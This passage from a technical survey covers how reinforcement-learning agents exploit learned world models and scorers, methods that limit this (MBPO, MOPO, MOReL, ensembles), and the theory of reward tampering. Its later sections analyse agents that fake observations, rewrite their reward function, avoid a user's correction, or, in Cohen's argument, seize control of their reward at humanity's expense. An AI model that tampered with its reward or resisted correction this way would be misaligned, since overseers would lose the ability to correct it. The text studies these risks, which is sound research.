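R̂ = (1 − αH)R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, even a clip with H = 1 keeps 70% of its reward. GRPO can cancel this penalty completely. If one attempt in eight is a false success and the rest are failures, its advantage is 2.47 whether its reward is 1 or 0.7, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. The penalty helps when the group also contains a sound success. With one sound success, one false success and six failures, their advantages are about 1.96 and 1.21, instead of 1.62 each.

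The results are mixed. Chen and colleagues compared the method with the same training without the correction, after 200 steps on LIBERO:

| Task group | Without the correction | With α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

On the Goal tasks, raising α to 1 increased success to 66.2%. At that setting a clip with H = 1 gets no reward, so GRPO can't restore it. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to more severe hallucination on these tasks. Choosing α this way requires tests in the real environment, as choosing the temperature did in VizDoom.

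In two tasks on a physical robot, the corrected policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, against 29 for Jiang and colleagues' method and 27 for imitation alone. A difference of three attempts could easily be chance. The detector is also a learned model, so a policy that trains against it for long enough might find hallucinations that it misses. None of these tests addresses that risk.

### Mixing real and imagined attempts

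Chang and colleagues keep some real attempts in the training instead. Their method, ReCal-VLA, has to decide how much weight to give the imagined attempts and how many real ones to collect. To do this, it periodically takes the actions from recorded real attempts and replays them in the video model. Each attempt then has a true advantage b and an imagined advantage a, from which the method calculates

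λ = Σab/Σa² and κ = Σab/Σb².

λ is the weight on imagined attempts, and falls when the model invents differences between attempts that really had the same result. κ falls when the model misses real differences, and a lower κ makes the method collect more real attempts.

Suppose the method replays two groups of four attempts. In the first, two attempts succeeded and the model judges all four correctly. In the second, all four failed but the model marks two as successes. The true advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the first group and zero in the second, while the imagined ones are 1, 1, −1 and −1 in both. This gives λ = 4/8 = 0.5 and κ = 4/4 = 1, so the method halves the weight on imagined attempts and collects only the minimum number of real ones. If the second group had contained two successes and the model had marked all four attempts as failures, λ would be 1 and κ would be 0.5. The imagined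 attempts would keep their full weight, and a quarter of all new attempts would be real.

When λ is below 0.5, using imagined advantages at full weight gives a larger squared error against the true advantages than setting them all to zero. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, λ stayed below 0.5 throughout, yet training on imagined attempts alone still raised success from 63.6% to 75.2%. Noisy advantages can evidently still move the policy in a useful direction on average.

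ReCal-VLA reached a success rate of 68.8% across all four groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 61.2% for imagined attempts alone. Most of the gain seems to come from adding real attempts and using them on tasks with mixed results. On the Spatial tasks, adding real attempts raised success from 75.2% to 80.6%, weighting by λ raised it to 81.4%, and choosing which tasks to use the real attempts on raised it to 85.0%.

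The method also worked on a real robot that folded T-shirts:

| Training | Robot attempts used in reinforcement learning | Success in 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 58% |
| Imagined attempts only | 0 | 68% |
| ReCal-VLA | 44 | 84% |
| Half real, half imagined | 80 | 84% |
| Real attempts only | 160 | 86% |

Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. The gap between 68% and 84% is larger, and only 44 real attempts closed most of the distance to the result of training on the robot alone.

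### When the world model learns to earn reward

In all these experiments, reward trains the policy, and the video model learns from recordings. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses reward to train the video model itself. The model generates several videos from a first image and a written description of a task. A scorer grades them, and GRPO trains the model to produce videos more like the higher-scoring ones. The video model, rather than the policy, can now learn to exploit the scorer, and it controls every pixel the scorer receives.

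Li and colleagues first trained video models with two general-purpose scorers, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. They describe four ways in which poor videos got high scores:

- Blur, shadows or objects in the way hid physical mistakes.
- The robot barely moved, which left less to get wrong.
- The background became simpler.
- The video appeared to follow the instruction but broke physical laws.

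In one example, a physically impossible attempt to open a tissue box scored 3 out of 5 for physics. But there is limited evidence that training caused these faults. The rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range instead of climbing, so the examples are better evidence that the scorers miss some faults than that a model learned to exploit those errors in scoring.

Their replacement scorer first describes the video without access to the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what was supposed to happen. It separately lists what the task requires, compares the two, and re-examines doubtful frames with the help of a motion tracker. The reward combines scores for the task (T), physics (P) and image quality (V), each at most 1:

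(0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V)(0.5 + 0.5P)

By this formula, a clear and physically plausible video of a robot failing its task would still get a reward of 0.3. A final rule sets the reward to zero if the task has failed or if something essential is hidden from view. On 60 clips that deserved no reward, the scorer gave a positive reward to 48 without this rule and to none with it. With a different underlying language model, the rule reduced the number from 51 to 3.

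VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex gave positive rewards to all 60 clips. This comparison may understate how well they work in training, because GRPO uses the differences between rewards within a group. A bad clip that scores 0.1 still gets a negative advantage if the others score 0.8. Li and colleagues also used these clips while developing their scorer, and an automatic system, not people, labeled them.

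Training with the new scorer improved three video models by 0.8 to 3.1 points on a test of whether their videos showed the right events. Li and colleagues did not test whether the models became better simulators for training robots, and there is reason to doubt it. A model that generates demonstrations should show success, but a simulator has to show whatever the robot's actions would cause. If designers applied the same reward to a model that takes robot actions as input, an accurate video of the gripper missing the cup would score zero, and a convincing video of the cup rising would score close to 1. Training would then favour the false success even if the scorer always judged correctly what the video showed. Fitting a model to its own predicted return creates the same problem. The remedy would be to reward the video for matching what really happened, including when the robot failed.

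## Methods that limit model exploitation, and where they fail

Designers can limit model exploitation by keeping the policy away from the model's errors or by correcting those errors. The best-known methods mostly do the first. They usually help, but their guarantees depend on assumptions that designers can rarely check, and some of the failures they prevent don't come from the model.

### Short trajectories from real states

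Errors build up along an imagined trajectory, so a simple precaution is to keep it short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this with model-based policy optimization (MBPO). The agent picks random states from its replay buffer, uses its model to simulate k steps from each under the current policy, and trains the policy on the results. Meanwhile, it keeps acting in the real environment and refitting the model.

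Janner and colleagues prove a limit on how far the real return can fall below the return that these short trajectories suggest. If R is the largest possible reward, the limit simplifies to

2R/(1 − γ) × [γᵏp/(1 − γ) + km]

where p measures how far the policy has moved since it last collected data, and m is the model's error on the states the new policy visits. Longer trajectories make the first term smaller, because the agent relies less on the old policy's data, but they add model error. Going from k steps to k + 1 is worthwhile as long as m is below γᵏp. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the best length is 69 steps.

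Nobody knows m until the new policy has collected data, so a more cautious version of the bound replaces m with the error on the old data plus 2p, to allow for the worst effect of the policy change. Each extra step then adds at least 2p of error and removes at most p. Taken literally, the bound therefore favours a length of zero, which means not using the model.

Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the error grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly in models trained on more data, which justifies short trajectories. The bound is still only a rough guide, because in the 69-step example it allows a shortfall of about 1,690R, although no return can exceed 100R.

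The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. On a hopping task, the best schedule lengthened the trajectories from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step trajectories gave much of the benefit. 200-step trajectories worked less well, and 500-step ones were too inaccurate for effective learning. The models also tended to underestimate real returns, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. Short trajectories may not explain all of these results, since MBPO also uses several models and keeps collecting data.

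### Several models instead of one

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) reports that, with a single model on a swimming task, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell.

Their method, ME-TRPO, trains an ensemble of models on the same data. The models differ only in their starting weights and in the order in which they receive the data. A randomly chosen model predicts each imagined step, so the policy can't rely on the quirks of any one model. This adds some unpredictability, as the higher temperature did in VizDoom. After every five policy updates, the method also checks how many of the K models predict an improvement, and continues only while

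(1/K) Σₖ 1[Ĵₖ(new policy) > Ĵₖ(old policy)] > 0.7

where the bracket counts 1 if model k prefers the new policy and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a change to the policy is harmful, but each model has a 30% chance of wrongly predicting an improvement. With one model, the change passes the check 30% of the time. With five models whose mistakes are independent, at least four must be wrong at once for the change to pass, which happens about 3% of the time. But if all five make the same mistakes, the change still passes 30% of the time.

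Performance improved as Kurutach and colleagues increased the number of models from one to 5, 10 and 20, especially on harder tasks. How they combined the models also mattered. Taking the mean or median of the models' predictions did not prevent overfitting on a running task, probably because the combined predictions amount to a single model with its own errors.

ME-TRPO does not guarantee that the policy won't exploit its models, and models trained on the same data can easily share an error. Berger and colleagues saw this in Dreamer's world model, where disagreement fell while the prediction error kept growing.

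### A penalty for uncertainty

An agent that learns from fixed recordings can't find out that its model was wrong, so designers often make it pessimistic. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, each model in an ensemble predicts a standard deviation along with the next state, and u is the largest of these standard deviations.

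The penalty can stop the cleaning robot from spinning. Suppose u is 0.3 at each step of spinning, 0.05 at each step of sweeping, and 0 for standing still. Over three steps with γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.81λ for spinning and 0.14λ for sweeping, which gives these imagined returns:

| λ | Sweep | Spin | Stand still | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.21 | 1.36 | Spin |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.40 | 1.36 | Sweep |
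| 4 | 1.22 | −1.04 | 1.36 | Stand still |

The robot sweeps if λ is between about 0.66 and 3. With a smaller λ it exploits its model, and with a larger one it is too cautious to clean. The recordings alone may not be enough to choose the right λ, and testing the robot to find it gives up some of the advantage of learning from recordings.

No value of λ will help if the uncertainty estimate is low where the model is wrong. If u were 0.05 for spinning too, both plans would get the same penalty and spinning would always beat sweeping.

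Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On a hopping task, using recordings made while a policy was being trained to partial skill, MOPO scored 67.5. MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 49.8, and imitation scored 11.8. But when half the recordings came from a fully trained policy, MOPO scored only 23.7, against 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for imitation. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which applies MOPO to chemotherapy, also notes that the method often fails to match expert behaviour in its data.

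### An imagined dead end

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp boundary instead of a gradual penalty. It compares four models' predictions for each state and action. If any two differ by more than a set threshold, the action counts as unknown in that state, and the imagined trajectory moves to a state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ there at every step. With κ = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward in HALT is −10.

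In the experiments without HALT, the same training procedure did well at first, but real performance often dropped after a few hundred updates. With HALT, learning was steadier, and the imagined return never rose far above the real one. MOReL averaged 64.4 on D4RL, compared with 36.6 for MOPO, and scored 108.7 on the hopping task with expert recordings. But MOPO did better on a running task with mixed recordings, scoring 53.1 to MOReL's 40.2.

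MOReL draws a sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar states, and it penalizes even one step across that boundary so heavily that it rules out any detour through unfamiliar states, however valuable. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a milder version that ends the trajectory in unreliable regions, with zero reward from then on. This discourages the agent from entering those regions only if it could otherwise expect positive rewards. If every step had a small negative reward, the agent would have an incentive to end the trajectory early.

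### What the guarantees require

MBPO, MOPO and MOReL have proofs behind them, but the proofs need conditions that the practical versions don't establish:

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| MBPO | The real return falls short of the imagined one by no more than the bound | Limits on the model's error and on the change in policy are known |
| MOPO | The real return is at least J(π) − 2λU(π), for every policy π | u never understates the model's error, λ is large enough, and the reward function is known |
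| MOReL | The imagined return can exceed the real one only by a limited amount | The model is accurate wherever the method labels an action as known, and the reward function is known |

In MOPO's guarantee, U(π) is the total discounted uncertainty that policy π encounters in the model. The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate a good policy's return by λU(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The required λ is γR/(1 − γ). With R = 1 and u = 0.01 everywhere, the guarantee limits the agent's loss to 1.8 out of a possible 10 if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 198, which exceeds the possible total of 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

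MOReL's loss depends on how soon the best policy would reach unknown states. If that happens after T steps, the loss is at most 2Rγᵀ/(1 − γ), plus terms that shrink with more data. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 73 for T = 100 and 1.3 for T = 500, before adding those terms. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from recorded data can do much better in the worst case, so some of the loss from pessimism is unavoidable.

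In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate the true error with an ensemble, and they acknowledge that this version of u has no theoretical guarantee. Their analysis also assumes a known reward function. If the reward is learned instead, a penalty for errors in the dynamics gives no protection when the reward model overrates a correctly predicted state. They suggest treating the reward as part of the predicted state, so that u has to cover both kinds of error. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward function.

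### Failures that a perfect model does not cure

Offline model-based methods can fail even with a perfect model, so model errors are not the whole problem. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* replaced the learned dynamics with the true ones on D4RL. This made the uncertainty penalties zero, so methods that differ only in those penalties became identical. They failed completely on most of the tasks.

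As in the paper's experiment on a flat plane, the value estimates exploded because training never corrected the values of states that only a trajectory's last step could reach. The policy also seemed to choose actions that led to these states, because their values were the most inflated.

False rewards in the model could not have caused the value estimates to explode. On one walking task, the imagined rewards would have had to be around 100 million to account for those estimates, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards.

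The paper concludes that uncertainty penalties work mainly by discouraging the agent from relying on these edge states, rather than by correcting for model errors. The penalty shrinks as the model improves, so the protection weakens. The paper's method, RAVL, makes the value estimates pessimistic and still works when the model is perfect.

This is strong evidence that people have blamed the model for some failures of the value function. Model exploitation still matters, because the VizDoom controller had no value function and still learned to stop the fireballs. The finding also applies mainly to methods that cut trajectories very short. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Kidambi and colleagues claim that MOReL doesn't need to cut them short. Longer trajectories should leave fewer edge states, but they give the model's errors more time to build up.

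Simulated states that could not occur can also pass hallucinated values on to real states. Aminmansour and colleagues built a small environment called BorderWorld to test for this problem. With an imperfect model, the earlier Dyna-style methods failed in BorderWorld, while the method that runs the model backwards succeeded. The results followed the same pattern on three standard benchmark tasks.

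Running a model backwards creates another problem, because the correct prediction changes as the agent's policy improves. If the kitchen and the bedroom both lead to the hall, the chance that a robot in the hall came from the kitchen depends on how often its policy takes it to the kitchen. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting the model's data with a fixed policy.

### Staying close to known behaviour

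Another way to avoid the model's errors is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings. Dreamer 4 does this by penalising departures from human play, and MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect during search. The drawback is that the best policy may differ from anything in the recordings.

Yu and colleagues demonstrated this with recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run. They changed the reward so that the cheetah also had to jump. The best recorded episode had a return of 1,809 under the new reward. Three methods that stay close to recorded behaviour averaged between 17 and 1,070, while MOPO averaged 4,017. MBPO reached 2,971 without any penalty, so most of the gain came from using a model. The penalty mattered much more when a four-legged robot had to run at a new angle, where MOPO averaged 2,531 and MBPO averaged 14.

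A compromise is to let the agent imagine new actions but limit how good they can look. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), give an unrecorded action the value

min(imagined value, highest value of a recorded action) + δ

where δ is a small adjustment. If sweeping is the best recorded action, with a value of 1.76, the cap cuts the value of spinning from 2.21 to 1.76. Spinning then has no advantage over sweeping, and a slightly negative δ makes sweeping the better choice. The same cap would apply to a new action that really was better.

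They prove that the resulting values converge with bounded error in environments with finitely many states, assuming that rewards change smoothly with the action and that the model's errors shrink with more data. They also found that CQL, which lowers the values of all unfamiliar actions, gave values well below the best returns in the recordings it learned from.

### Rejecting impossible states

Some planners choose a target state and then work out how to reach it. If a generative model proposes the targets, some may be impossible, such as a spotless room behind a solid wall. The agent has never experienced such a state, so its estimate of the state's value is unreliable.

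*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) adds a learned evaluator that estimates whether the agent could reach each target and discards those that seem infeasible. This greatly reduced the harm from hallucinated targets in several kinds of planning agents. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the evaluator to a firewall and to the system in the human brain that checks beliefs.

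The method covers planners that propose target states, but not yet those that propose actions. It also relies on the evaluator being right about states the agent has never seen. HaWMPO's detector for generated video has the same weakness, although it lowers the reward for a doubtful video instead of discarding it.

### Collecting data where the policy now goes

If the agent can still act in the real environment, exploiting an error in its world model can lead to the error being corrected, as with the robot's spin. For DreamerV3 agents that otherwise learned from another agent's recordings, a small share of their own experience was usually enough.

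An experiment by Kurutach and colleagues suggests that preventing every mistake can be harmful. They stopped each round of policy training as soon as the real return stopped improving. An ordinary agent could not know when this happened, yet the method performed worse than ME-TRPO's usual check. They attribute this to excessive caution, which left too little exploration to train a good model.

Pessimism and data collection can therefore work against each other. A policy that avoids uncertain states never gathers the data that would make them less uncertain. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, address this in agents that learn to imitate an expert. They train two policies, with imagined rewards

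main policy: D − αU
explorer: D + βUG

where D measures resemblance to the expert, U is the disagreement among an ensemble of models, and G estimates whether the main policy could get back to expert-like behaviour afterwards. The explorer looks for states that the model doesn't understand but the main policy could recover from. It controls 150 of the 500 steps in a full training episode, in short bursts, and takes no part after training.

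They report better imitation for the same amount of real experience on movement, navigation and manipulation tasks. However, the method also uses the world model to estimate recoverability in the states where the model is least reliable. The model might wrongly predict that a robot can recover from a step near the stairs, and the attempt would correct this error only after the robot had fallen.

Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), use disagreement for both purposes in a single DreamerV3 agent. It earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, but its training leaves out the least reliable imagined trajectories. Uncertainty normally rises along a trajectory, so the filter compares each step with the average for that step. It flags step t if

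uₜ > μₜ + βσₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the running mean and standard deviation of the uncertainty at that step. If too large a share of a trajectory's steps are flagged, the whole trajectory is left out.

In a driving simulator, this raised the average episode reward from 375 to 476 and the distance driven from 391 to 502 metres. Crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064, but was about the same per metre. Because the filter compares trajectories with one another, it can't detect a model that is unreliable everywhere. If uncertainty rose across all trajectories, the threshold would soon rise too.

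### Repairing the model without new experience

A model can also learn to recover from its own mistakes. Talvitie demonstrated this in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014), using a miniature golf game with tiny black-and-white images. The model predicted each pixel from a neighbourhood too small to show whether the ball was about to hit a wall. It sometimes produced a stray pixel, which led to more errors until the image was meaningless.

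Talvitie's remedy, hallucinated replay, trains the model with some of its own flawed images as input and the real next image as the correct output. The model learned to remove the stray pixels. Planning improved from no better than random to nearly perfect, even though the model's predictions from real images did not become more accurate.

The method works only if the environment is deterministic. When outcomes depend on chance, an imagined image may differ from the recorded one because it shows another possible outcome. The recorded next image would then be the wrong answer.

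Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose using human judgement to correct a model. People compare two imagined trajectories and choose the more realistic one. If ℓ(A) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to trajectory A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

For example, if ℓ(A) is −2 and ℓ(B) is −3, this chance is 73%. Training adjusts the model so that these predictions match the actual choices, which makes realistic transitions more probable.

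Raters have to judge how realistic a trajectory is, not how successful. A person asked which trajectory solved a maze better might choose one in which the agent passed through a wall, and this would reinforce the error.

A preference comparison contains much less information than a recorded transition. A model learned from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match or beat one learned from 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts with an existing model and mostly collects comparisons of trajectories that begin where an ensemble's predictions differ. With 1,600 comparisons on 10-by-10 mazes, it raised the share of correct transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for random starting points. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while random starting points made it worse.

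These results come from small environments, and a program that knew the true dynamics made the comparisons instead of people. Bhamidipaty and colleagues judged the repairs by the model's accuracy and uncertainty, not by whether a policy trained in the repaired model earned more real reward. RENEW asks for comparisons where the models in its ensemble disagree, so it may overlook an error that they all share. People could catch such an error only if it appeared in a trajectory they were shown and looked wrong to them.

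## Using an accurate model to plan reward tampering

A more accurate model would not stop the cleaning robot from pressing its camera against a white wall, because the robot already predicts correctly that the wall will score 1. Any remedy has to change how the robot uses its predictions. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely which idealised agents would plan to tamper with their reward, and how a designer could remove the incentive. They disagree about whether agents trained by ordinary methods would have that incentive.

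### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose observations all pass through a device that the agent can program. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program d. If the world produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o). At first the device passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can see a spotless room forever just by writing a program that always outputs that observation.

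Ring and Orseau model their agents on AIXI, so the agents plan perfectly. They also assume that each agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists. What it does then depends on what it maximises:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward in its observations | Yes, to output a reward of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Yes, to output the observations that count as success |
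| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to output something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | No |

The argument about the reinforcement learning agent compares guaranteed and best possible outcomes. Let P be the probability that the box is real, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since it pays 1 if the box is real and at worst 0 otherwise. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

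P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If the agent averages a reward of 0.5 from honest work, it switches by the time it is 67% sure of the box. If it averages 0.9, it may not switch until it is 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent will use the box at a much lower chance of success, because its goal loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching the real goal takes ten steps and the box can fake it in three, faking it is worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much, so the agent uses the box even if it has only a 1% chance of working. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from observations it has programmed itself, so it keeps observing the world.

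Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, any damaged agent gets a reward of zero, while the intact one can set its own reward to 1. The best reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because it already has the maximum reward and only needs to keep it. It can also overwrite the reward while still watching for threats, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their real observations to use the delusion box.

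### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

The delusion box corrupts the information the reward depends on. An agent could also change the rule that turns this information into a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies both kinds of tampering in a small grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

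In the version with reward function tampering, two tiles hold the numbers that set the reward for a diamond and for a rock. Stepping on a tile flips its number between −1 and 1. The numbers start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks, but they change to the intended values if the agent visits a tile that represents the user. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both numbers to 1 and collect both diamonds and rocks.

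Everitt and colleagues also count walking around the user as tampering. They define tampering as breaking the conditions under which the designers expect the reward function to match their intentions. Here the conditions are that the agent leaves the two tiles alone and does not avoid the correction. Whether an action counts as tampering therefore depends on what the designers had in mind as well as on the layout of the grid.

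In the version with input tampering, the agent sees only four squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. Another tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fakes and then going to the goal area.

The fakes also hide the real squares, which gives the agent some reason not to use them. It loses that reason if the reward function has its own sensor. A cleaning robot that steers with one camera and gets its score from another could cover the scoring camera and still find its way around.

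### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives with *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. For the cleaning robot, two of the paths would be

action → dust → camera image → reward

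action → scoring program → reward

The designers want the robot to earn its reward along the upper path, but the lower one is also open to it.

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise its reward. Together, these conditions require a chain of arrows in the diagram from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Without such a chain, the agent has no such instrumental goal, however capable it is.

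A diagram can't prove that an incentive to tamper exists, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another. If the scoring program already gives every image a 1, the path through the program is still there, but the robot can gain nothing by changing the program. A diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper, but only if it includes every arrow that exists in the real system, and a designer could easily leave one out.

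### Scoring the future with today's reward function

The main remedy for reward function tampering removes the path through the scoring program. Everitt and colleagues call it *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for a "Gödel machine", an agent that can rewrite any of its own code, and credit Dewey (2011) among others with discussing it. At each step, the agent does the following:

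1. It takes the reward function as it stands now.
2. It uses its world model to predict the states that would follow from each plan, including plans that change the reward function.
3. It scores all those states with the function from step 1.
4. It carries out the first action of the best plan.

If θₜ denotes the reward function at time t, a standard agent at time k maximises the sum of future rewards R(sₜ; θₜ). The modified agent instead maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ). Its actions cannot change θₖ, which was fixed when it made its decision.

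Suppose the cleaning robot can overwrite its scoring program in one step, after which every image scores 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns over three steps are:

| Plan | Reward the robot would receive | Score from today's program |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep the floor | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Overwrite the scoring program | 2.21 | 1.36 |
| Press the camera against the wall | 2.21 | 2.21 |

A standard robot would choose to overwrite the program. The remedy changes only the scoring, so the robot's model still predicts the same half-dirty room. The robot now scores that room 0.5 at every step, which makes sweeping the better choice.

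The method does not help in the bottom row, where the robot still drives to the wall because today's program gives a white image a 1. Ring and Orseau likewise note that the Gödel machine would not be immune to the delusion box.

To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider rewards that depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Such a reward function could give no reward to a robot that has just driven up to a wall. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a suitable function must exist, since it could reward only that policy. However, a designer who could write that function could usually program the behaviour directly. Another option is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the room.

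Current-RF optimisation also requires an agent that can apply its actual reward function to imagined states. The cleaning robot can do this if its model predicts images, but MuZero and DreamerV3 use a reward model learned from the rewards they have received. If a robot with a learned reward model once overwrote its program and stored the results, the reward model would learn that dirty floors now score 1. The robot would then favour the tampered function, which current-RF optimisation is meant to prevent.

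### When the reward function is going to change

An agent that always uses its current reward function may pursue different things at different times. In the grid, it might push rocks into the goal area and then, after the user corrects it, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Whether it allows the correction depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. The current function gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, and the agent can go past the user or around. If it goes past, the correction will make it deliver the diamond. Counting only what ends up in the goal area, the plans compare as follows:

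| Route | What the agent would really deliver | Score if it foresees its change of aim | Score if it ignores the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | One diamond | −1 | 2 |
| Around the user | Two rocks | 2 | 2 |

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that foresees the change to its reward function *TI-considering*, where TI stands for time inconsistency. The agent goes around the user because a later version of itself that collects diamonds would score badly under its current reward function. This design removes the agent's incentive to inflate its reward, but it also gives the agent an incentive to protect its current reward function, even if that function is mistaken.

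A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would always pursue its current reward function. It expects to deliver two rocks by either route, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out. In the grid, it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. But this indifference also means it would not protect its reward function from accidents. A designer has to decide whether protection from accidents matters more than the ability to make corrections.

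These results depend on conditions that may not hold in practice. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world rather than its own future settings. The result for TI-considering agents also requires that changes to the function carry no information about what will happen next.

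A different approach treats the designers' intentions as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about them. The agent in the grid would then go straight to the user, because learning what to collect helps it collect the right thing. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might use unacceptable means to learn people's preferences, such as forcible interrogation. It could also dismiss a genuine correction if the designers misjudged how reliable corrections are.

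### Would a trained agent plan for reward at all?

The theory so far starts from agents that plan to maximise future reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that sufficiently advanced agents would come to plan to maximise the reward signal itself. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

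Everything the agent has seen fits two explanations: its reward might be the number on the box, or it might be the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will receive the number on the paper, which rules out the first explanation, the one its designers hoped for. From then on, it has reason to control the camera rather than improve the world.

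In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so recognises when a test is worth its cost.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
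4. Tests are cheap.
5. Some sequence of its actions would give it secure control over its reward.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it, at any game it is possible to win.

With all six in place, Cohen and Hutter conclude in an article for The Decoder that the agent would leave no energy for human survival, because it could always use more to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people.

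Whether the agent runs the test depends heavily on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step honestly, would earn 1 by controlling the camera, and gives the camera explanation a 10% chance. The test takes one step, so the agent gives up the 0.6 it would have earned. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is about 0.1 × 0.4 × 999, or 40, which far exceeds that loss. With five steps left, the expected gain is only 0.16. Cohen accepts that an agent with a short enough horizon should not behave this way. Nor should one that only plays chess, since "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth, and moving pawns offers hardly any way to test the difference.

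The interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that the agent could then believe that its reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button marking a false reward. That explanation still fits the data, but with enough such complications, the intended explanation might look simpler.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, which predates Cohen and colleagues' paper, Turner (2022) disputes the premise that training on reward produces agents that aim at reward. Turner imagines someone who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to pick up the rubbish, such as recognising it and reaching for it. Turner argues that even after the robot learns that the button causes the reinforcement, it has no reason to press it,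 because training has never strengthened a habit of seeking reinforcement. If the robot now cares about tidying up, it has a reason to avoid pressing the button, since that would train it to care about something else.

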